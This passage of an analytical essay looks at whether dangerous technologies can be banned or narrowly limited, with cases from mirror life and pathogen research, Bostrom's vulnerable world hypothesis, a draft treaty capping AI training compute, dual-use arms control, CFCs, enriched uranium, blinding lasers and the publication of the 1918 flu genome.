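Formal support for a halt has grown anyway. At a February 2025 meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not fund work aimed at mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and "increas[e] the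 range of actors who might attempt" it. The board's brief, *Mirror Life*, calls for international guardrails well before that point. The American policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money can no longer pay for it.

Much of this discussion has one organiser, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The scientists who issued the warning convene meetings through it, and it also paid for the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Having a common organiser doesn't make the conclusions wrong, and critics took part, but the endorsements are less independent of each other than their number suggests.

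### Why some halts held

The table compares the halts. It treats the three pauses in pathogen research separately because different people imposed them.

| Halt | What stopped | Who decided | How long | Who broke it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Leading scientists in the field | About 7 months | No known violator | Graded precautions, then NIH guidelines |
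| Bird flu, 2012 | Making H5N1 spread better in mammals | 39 flu researchers | One year, planned as 60 days | No known violator | National conditions for the work |
| Pathogen funding, 2014 | New federal grants for work on three kinds of virus | White House | Three years | Disputed, because of the definition | Review before funding |
| Pathogen funding, 2025 | Federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research | President Trump | Until agencies apply the 2026 policy | No established case | A funding ban with no end date |
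| Heritable editing, 2015 | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Summit organisers, and many governments by law | Continuing | He Jiankui | Nothing, though China added a criminal law |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Work aimed at mirror organisms | Scientists in the field, then funders | Continuing | No known violator | Nothing yet |

The voluntary halts that nobody is known to have broken were either short or covered something nobody could yet do. This is partly because the risk of a violation grows with the number of laboratories, as in the unilateralist's curse, and with the length of the halt. If each laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of doing the forbidden experiment, a one-year halt covering 20 laboratories has about a 2% chance of failing, while a ten-year halt covering 1,000 is almost certain to fail. In 1974 only a few groups could do the experiments, and people who had signed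 the letter led several of them. By 2018 laboratories all over the world were using CRISPR.

Stopping was also easier when scientists had little to give up. Berg and his colleagues postponed their experiments and later did most of them. The flu researchers offered only a delay. Adamala gave up a real ambition, but she and others in the field could still work on synthetic cells and mirror molecules. He Jiankui, who went ahead, expected fame from being first and had no prospect of getting permission at a future meeting anytime soon.

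Withholding funding has stopped experiments more effectively than appeals to scientists, but only where the scientists relied on that funding. When the American government stopped paying for certain experiments in 2014, the laboratories that depended on its money stopped too, whatever they thought of the decision. But He Jiankui had raised his own funds, and the companies now interested in embryo editing have private investors. Looking back on Asilomar in 2008, Berg similarly thought that scientists in public institutions should settle such questions with the public early, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research.

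The Mint opinion column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the success of the mirror-life halt to five conditions. Scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money depended on creating mirror organisms, the community was small, no state was trying to get there first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. The list fits the other cases fairly well. Commercial money now depends on heritable editing, and its research community is no longer small. The bird flu researchers were never willing to abandon their own work. But the column claims that all five conditions had to hold at once, which a single case cannot show, and the scientists of 1974 kept their halt without agreeing that the harm would be uncontainable.

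It is also too early to call the mirror-life halt a success. Fady complained in early 2026 that major scientific bodies had still not imposed even a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. The halt rests on an informal understanding, some funders' rules and a US ban on federal funding, and so far it has stopped only work that nobody could have finished for at least a decade. It will be harder to maintain if mirror components become cheap, because more laboratories could then attempt the last steps, including some that had no part in the original agreement and don't need public grants.

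## What would enforcing a broad ban require?

Kurzweil warned that a broad ban would leave the work to irresponsible people operating underground, and Max More argued that policing a ban everywhere would require a tyranny. Kurzweil combined both objections in *The Singularity Is Near*. He thought that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop these technologies from advancing, and that even this would probably fail because the remaining underground work would favour destructive uses.

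Together the objections form a dilemma, since loose policing lets forbidden work continue underground and very tight policing is tyrannical. The dilemma is more serious the smaller a dangerous project can be. Governments can limit uranium enrichment without watching ordinary people, because an enrichment plant is large and needs specialised equipment. If a few people could do the forbidden work at home with common tools, inspectors would have to look inside homes.

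### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* examined the case where the work is easy to hide. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributed to luck.

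His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when almost everyone supports the law.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
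3. People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagined that Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

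Szilard could not have kept such a secret for long, because persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, universities would have closed their physics departments, and the expelled students would have speculated about the reason until some of them worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered the secret independently. Governments might then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, using informers, raids on homes and executions, while people abandoned the cities. Bostrom called this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

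In Bostrom's example, the ban on physics fails and the ban on materials needs a police state, which supports both objections to a ban. But this holds only for a weapon that anybody can make from household goods, and Bostrom chose the example because real nuclear weapons cannot be made that way.

Bostrom had a separate reason for doubting relinquishment as a general solution. He defined technology so broadly that it includes scientific ideas and ways of organising institutions, so giving it up would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. That is hardly realistic, and he thought permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. This is a good argument against giving up all technology, but Joy never proposed that, and it has little bearing on giving up one field. Bostrom also favoured some narrow limits, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, which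 might let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant. Without that research, the world would miss out only on slightly cheaper nuclear power.

### What preventive policing would involve

If relinquishment cannot protect a vulnerable world, changing people's motives would not do much either. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person, a hundred or a million. Halving their number reduces it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude ($\log_{10} 2$), so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, halving would prevent devastation in about 10% to 5% of cases.

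Bostrom concluded that states would need to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. He sketched a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He estimated that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, the whole system would cost less than 1% of world output. He thought that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

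A rough calculation shows how accurate such a system would have to be. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment, which makes at least 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. To jail no more than a hundred innocent people for each would-be murderer, the system could wrongly accuse at most one innocent person in 10,000, or 800,000 people in all. If it caught 99.9% of the would-be murderers, eight would still get through. Civilisation could survive if each of the eight destroyed a city, but not if each could end the world.

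Surveillance of citizens does not stop governments from using a dangerous technology themselves, as each might if a new weapon let whoever struck first win a war. Bostrom thought that preventing this would require a global authority able to compel any state, a role that a single dominant superpower could in theory fill. The authority would also have to force surveillance on states that refused it, even those whose constitutions protect privacy. He doubted that the world could wait for clear evidence of a threat before building such institutions, because states had failed to remove the nuclear danger after decades of knowing about it.

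He acknowledged that these powers could help despots crush rebellion and make people afraid to hold unusual opinions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He did not judge whether the benefits outweighed these dangers, which leaves a large gap in the argument because a permanent global tyranny would itself be a catastrophe. The strength of this case for universal surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true and how likely the surveillance is to end in tyranny, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

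Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to anything like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without the new powers Bostrom described. Nielsen had believed something similar for most of his life, but Bostrom's argument made him doubt that open, aggressive research in basic science should continue forever.

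Nielsen argued that a simple recipe for disaster could exist without ever having occurred by chance. Chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagined a planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was and would have had no small fires to warn them. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could use a little oxygen and a spark to start a blaze that spread across the sand, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide.

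Nielsen wanted a way to steer technology while keeping most of the benefits of liberal institutions, including markets. One possibility Nielsen raised was a tax on the dangers AI creates. A tax could make companies more careful, but it would not deter the few people Bostrom worried about most, who want to cause destruction whatever the consequences for themselves.

### Would regulation be easier to enforce?

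Hughes wanted global regulation instead of moratoria, which he thought "cannot and will not be implemented". Such regulation would need international agencies strong enough to make countries comply.

Hughes acknowledged that the world was far from having such agencies. The international body that sets food standards relies on voluntary compliance. The United States and Russia had refused to allow inspections of nuclear sites "anytime, anywhere". The United Nations had been unable to make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate fully with inspectors, and its members would not create a permanent force to enforce international law.

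These weaknesses also make a ban hard to enforce. Countries and companies would, however, have less reason to resist regulation, because it would let them keep a technology's benefits. Fewer people would then work in secret, and regulators would know about most laboratories. But somebody making a weapon would not apply for a licence, so the agency would still have to find and stop them. It would also have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, a difficulty that already weakens the ban on biological weapons. Hughes's alternative therefore helps far more with consent than with enforcement. An agency strong enough to enforce his rules could probably enforce some bans as well.

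### A draft ban on superintelligence

The most developed design for a broad ban concerns AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The treaty would last until countries could develop superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. It would cover all superintelligence research but let people keep using existing AI.

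The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. A technical body would run it day to day, and either country could veto that body's decisions. (Whether they would want to join is a separate question, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither is worried enough yet.)

The first control is a set of limits on training. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, that adjust its internal numbers. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses the number of operations as a proxy for them.

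| Training run | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | More than $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | More than $10^{23}$ | Banned |
| Any run below those limits | More than $10^{22}$ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Small run | Less than $10^{22}$ | No approval or monitoring |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded $10^{24}$. Many of these are free to download, so governments could not recall them. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from greatly improving these models. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

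The second control is on chips. The draft measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to give two weeks' notice before moving them. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

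Inspectors would then check how people used the chips. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one does. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, the facility would have to switch off its chips.

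The third control would restrict research on more efficient ways to train general AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, publish or teach it. Research on narrow applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

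### How the 2023 draft differed

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft from two years earlier, also proposed a limit of $10^{24}$ operations, with regulation starting at $10^{21}$. Members would test emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run and meet every year to revise the limits as algorithms improved.

Miotti's draft was weaker on enforcement. Countries would report their own large concentrations of hardware, then negotiate to create an agency to check the reports. The draft did not ban research into better algorithms, so members could respond to such research only by repeatedly lowering the limits. It went further in one respect, by banning the possession and use of models above the limit as well as their creation. The ban on possession and use would have been hard to enforce once anyone could download such models, and the 2025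 draft dropped it.

Both drafts set the upper limit at $10^{24}$ operations, but that many operations could train a better model in 2025 than in 2023. If efficiency tripled each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, $10^{24}$ operations in 2025 were equivalent to about $9 \times 10^{24}$ in 2023.

### Why chips are easier to watch than ideas

The industry that makes the best AI chips is unusually concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three firms dominate the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but nobody can yet set up a factory for these chips in secret.

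Large data centres are also hard to hide. Each H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 chips alone need about 70 megawatts. They also need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues calculated how long groups of different sizes would need to reach the limits. The last column gives their view of how hard each would be to find.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach $10^{22}$ | Time to reach $10^{24}$ | Difficulty of finding them |
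|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Possibly quite hard |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Hard |

Enforcement is weakest in the middle of the table. By the draft's estimate, smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Somebody who hid 1,000 of them could complete a banned run of $10^{24}$ operations in 12 days, though it would only produce a model of a kind that already exists. A run of $10^{26}$ operations, closer to the largest of 2025, would take the same chips more than three years.

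The objection that a ban would drive work underground is fairly weak for frontier AI training with 2025 methods, because a secret project would need thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many skilled people. A government might manage that, but a small group could not.

Knowledge leaves none of these physical traces. A new training method can fit in a short document, and a researcher can think of one without any equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Watching those people seems possible, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

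### How the limits wear down

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The 2025 draft relies on a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, by late 2026 a run at the $10^{24}$ limit would match what $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations achieved a year earlier. After one year of such progress, sixteen H100s would need eight months to match a run that had taken them two years. After three years, they would need 27 days.

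The gap between the banned runs and the unmonitored ones is a factor of 100. If efficiency improves by a factor $r$ each year, the gap closes after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}$$

years. With $r = 3$ this is about 4.2 years, after which anybody could legally and privately do what the agreement had originally banned. Officials could lower the limits, but they would then have to find ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they regard monitoring those as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

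This is their reason for restricting research. If the restrictions slowed progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, the gap would last almost 18 years. The restrictions therefore determine whether the agreement could last for decades or only a few years, but they are the hardest part to verify. A single discovery could undo much of the benefit. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

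The threefold rate may be too high for small projects. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the measured efficiency gain appears only in large training runs, and that progress for small models had been far slower than assumed. If they are right, hidden projects would advance more slowly than these calculations suggest.

Cheaper hardware makes enforcement harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 30% a year. The draft sets its limits in H100-equivalents, so better chips would not let anyone legally own more computing power. But an illegal collection of chips would be cheaper, take up less space and use less electricity, which is why the draft also restricts chip design.

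Developers can also spread training over many sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 6% of the upper limit. Each group had fewer than the 16 chips that owners would have to declare. The draft would still forbid such a project without approval, because it counts chips working together as one cluster, but inspectors looking for large buildings would not find it.

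Finally, people can get more out of the models they already have. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that using the models of August 2025 would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If later models could do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control what people run as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the assumption about model capabilities is now one of the weakest in the draft.

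### Liberty and concentrated power

The draft agreement would place data centres, chip factories and some thousands of researchers under close watch and leave almost everyone else alone. This is far less surveillance than Bostrom's Panopticon. More and Kurzweil were therefore wrong to think that any broad ban needs a totalitarian state, at least while the banned work depends on rare equipment. But the agreement would have to become more intrusive as that dependence weakened.

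A broad ban would burden researchers heavily from the start. Governments would decide which ideas people could publish or teach, and would track where some researchers worked. The head of the technical body could widen the definition of restricted research immediately for 30 days if delay would be a security risk, and for longer with the Executive Council's approval. The draft cites American precedents, such as the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. These precedents show that a democracy can restrict research without becoming a dictatorship, though far fewer physicists worked on bombs than people now work on machine learning.

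Power among countries would be even more concentrated. The United States and China could amend the agreement for every member without the others voting. They would also see all the information the technical body collected, and their inspectors would have to approve every medium-sized training run in the world. Other governments might reasonably suspect that the two countries were protecting their lead in AI, as the Soviet Union suspected the United States of using the Baruch Plan to protect its lead in nuclear weapons.

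Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse. If a company builds an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They think narrow powers, openness and shared international control would limit abuse. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who think it is far off or impossible would see the agreement as creating powers of control without a present threat to justify them.

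The two leading powers would also be hard to hold to the rules. Members could demand inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries rely on their own spies and satellites. Those would probably find a very large data centre, but the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a determined government can hide in ordinary-looking buildings.

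### The risk of war

Because one superintelligence could endanger everyone, the draft would allow force against countries that never joined. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Members would promise not to retaliate against each other for such attacks. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

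A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before it left. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues argue that the threat of attack is more likely to deter people if it is stated openly, and that attacks should be a last resort. As precedents, they cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They add that these show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures will work. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A country that had not signed the agreement would not be bound by the members' promise to accept attacks, and seven countries besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Bombing a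 data centre in one of them could start a nuclear war, the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent.

The drafters also considered destroying all AI chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others time to respond without force. They rejected this because they were optimistic that monitoring would work and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They also describe an option in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Using them would be less dangerous than an air strike, but each country would have to trust the other not to use the switches in an ordinary dispute.

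Governments could also attack by mistake, and the Council would review an attack only after it had happened. Hughes noted that the American government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors, and the invaders then found no active programme to build such weapons. A data centre could be even easier to misjudge, because the same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. As algorithms improved, suspicious sites would become smaller and look more like ordinary businesses, so governments would have to decide on weaker evidence whether to attack.

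## Can the dangerous part of a technology be separated from the useful part?

A fine-grained ban makes sense only if people can give up the dangerous part of a technology and keep the rest. Theodore Kaczynski thought they couldn't. In a passage Kurzweil quoted in his reply to Joy, Kaczynski described modern technology as a single system whose parts all depend on one another. He gave the example of medicine, where progress depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and advanced treatments need equipment that only a rich, technologically advanced society can provide. He concluded that anyone who wants the medicine has to accept the whole system, including the parts that do harm.

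Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the dangerous parts of technology can't be separated from the useful parts, but disagreed with him about whether the benefits outweigh the harm. That concession is awkward for someone who favours narrow bans, because if nobody can remove nanotechnology from the rest of technology, it isn't obvious why anybody could remove free-roaming replicators from nanotechnology. Kurzweil then gave his examples of fine-grained relinquishment without addressing this problem.

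The best reply to Kaczynski is that dangerous technologies often depend on useful ones that don't depend on them. Chemistry doesn't depend on nerve gas, for example, and medicine needs microbiology but has never needed anthrax bombs. Kaczynski's argument shows that people can't give up chemistry and keep medicine, but it doesn't rule out giving up a technology that nothing else depends on.

However, if people keep the chemistry, somebody can use it to make nerve gas again. A narrow limit therefore has to meet two conditions. Useful work must be possible without the forbidden part, and other people must be able to tell when somebody is making that part. Kaczynski's objection concerns only the first, but the second has caused at least as much trouble.

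### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Nearly every weapon shares technology with civilian products, yet states have agreed to limit only some weapons. In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to explain why by grading each technology on two features.

They called the first distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how similar the two production processes are, where the products are deployed, and how quickly one use could be converted into the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

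The other feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe argued that integration matters because inspectors of a widely used technology learn more than they came to find out. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also discover weaknesses in other military drones and the trade secrets of commercial ones, whereas an inspector at a uranium plant learns very little about the country's tanks. This concern is separate from Kaczynski's argument that a widely used technology is hard to give up.

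Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies used as weapons or to carry weapons. They divided these into 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

| Military and civilian uses | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to a limit (2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970) | States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections (16 cases, including warships) |
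| Hard to tell apart | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" where limits almost always fail (5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones) |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had to let inspectors inside. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider security concern and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, by contrast, required no inspections, because heavy guns and armour made a battleship hard to mistake for a cargo vessel.

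A technology's position in the table can also change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviets were launching satellites with the same boosters and from the same sites as their missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and launched from well-known pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

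Weapons in space, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from useful spacecraft. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials were confident that they could recognise such a weapon. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, the Americans refused, and three rounds of talks failed.

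These histories are convincing, but the evidence for the dead zone is thin. One of its five cases is motor vehicles, which few governments can ever have wanted to limit. Another includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe count as support for their theory because compliance is so hard to verify. But if a treaty that almost every country has joined supports the theory, the theory becomes difficult to refute. Vaynman and Volpe also studied bargains between states, whereas Joy worried about individuals and small groups, who don't make such bargains.

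Vaynman and Volpe suggested limiting how states use technologies in the dead zone, where they expected AI to fall, instead of limiting possession. They acknowledged that others could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for an attack on a satellite, but a response to an engineered plague would come far too late.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the clearest case of a successful separation. They cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, but they also destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every country has ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and governments have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

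The separation worked because people wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it. However, good substitutes still had to be developed. Chemical companies cut back their research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. The prospect of a ban therefore helped to make the dangerous part separable. This is a reason not to wait for a harmless alternative before agreeing to any limit.

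From 1992, governments could exempt a use as essential if health, safety or the functioning of society required it and no feasible substitute existed. Asthma inhalers qualified. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* also lists a fumigant for crops and shipping packages. The essential-use exemptions for CFCs in 1999 total about 9,100 tonnes in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*. The world had been using more than a million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s, so these exemptions did very little harm to the ozone layer.

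Scientists could also detect cheating, because CFCs end up in air that anybody can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

The substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFC use by 80% by 2047, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. Correcting this side effect took almost 30 years from the first treaty, and such a slow correction was possible because the harm built up gradually.

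### Enriched uranium

Uranium's dangerous use is harder to separate from its useful one, because reactor fuel and bomb material differ mainly in their share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5%, while bomb makers want about 90%, and the same machines can produce both.

Reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade uranium than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If enrichment keeps all 7, reaching 90% means removing about 992 of the other atoms. Enriching to 3.67%, the limit Iran accepted in its 2015 agreement with six world powers, removes 809 of them, and enriching to 60%, the level Iran later reached, removes 988. These counts are only a rough guide to the work involved, but they show why a country with a large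 stock of reactor fuel has a head start on a bomb.

A limit on enrichment therefore gives warning more than it separates the dangerous part of the technology from the useful part. While the agreement was working, inspectors could see how much uranium Iran had and how enriched it was. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, and the world knew. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

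That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the warning system broke down. Inspectors had been visiting almost daily, but by November 2026 they could not verify where the 60% uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let inspectors enter. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. The strikes badly damaged Iran's plants, but they also left other countries knowing much less about what remained.

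Experts also disagree about where the danger begins. By international convention, uranium counts as "highly enriched", and directly usable in weapons, at 20% enrichment. Many proposed small reactors would use fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons is below 20%, so some fuel under the official threshold would be dangerous too. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, objected to the article in an open letter.

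In January 2025 the head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons said she was finalising plans for a National Academies study of the question. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that she thought the danger also depended on the type of reactor and on the form and quantity of the fuel. If so, no single percentage can mark the boundary. But inspectors would find a rule that weighed all these factors harder to apply, and governments could dispute it more easily.

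### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of these lasers can injure eyes. By the early 1990s several countries were also developing lasers meant to blind enemy soldiers permanently. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol that banned using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The United States cancelled a portable laser weapon that month, although China had offered one for sale earlier that year.

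The protocol bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their rangefinders. Vaynman and Volpe list the limits on laser weapons among those that states could monitor with their own intelligence. States also gave up little, because armies have many other ways to stop a soldier. The prospect of thousands of blinded veterans horrified the public as well. Nobody has documented widespread use of blinding lasers in a war since.

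Governments agreed so easily because the rule was very narrow. The protocol does not prohibit developing or making the weapons. It also permits blinding as an incidental effect of other lasers, and it permits dazzlers, which are meant to overwhelm sight only temporarily but can cause lasting injury at short range. The ban is good evidence that governments can act before a weapon becomes common, but weak evidence that they would give up one they badly wanted.

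### Knowledge

Unlike an enrichment plant, a published discovery has no fixed location. It gives vaccine designers and would-be murderers the same information, and nobody can withdraw it. The best-known example is the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, and Joy and Kurzweil took the same side on its publication.

Kurzweil and Joy argued that an atomic bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, while a deadly and highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions. They were dismayed that *Science* had made posting the full genome a condition of publication. They proposed that scientists instead publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might partly explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances.

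The case for publishing was that a similar virus might emerge naturally. In *H1N1-influenza as Lazarus*, a commentary on the first recovery of the virus's genetic material, Lederberg had warned that this family of viruses still circulates in birds and remains a constant threat. An American advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the 2005 work and unanimously supported publication. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel prize-winning biologist, argued in *Science* that scientists needed the information to develop treatments and vaccines, and that publishing it served both national security and public health.

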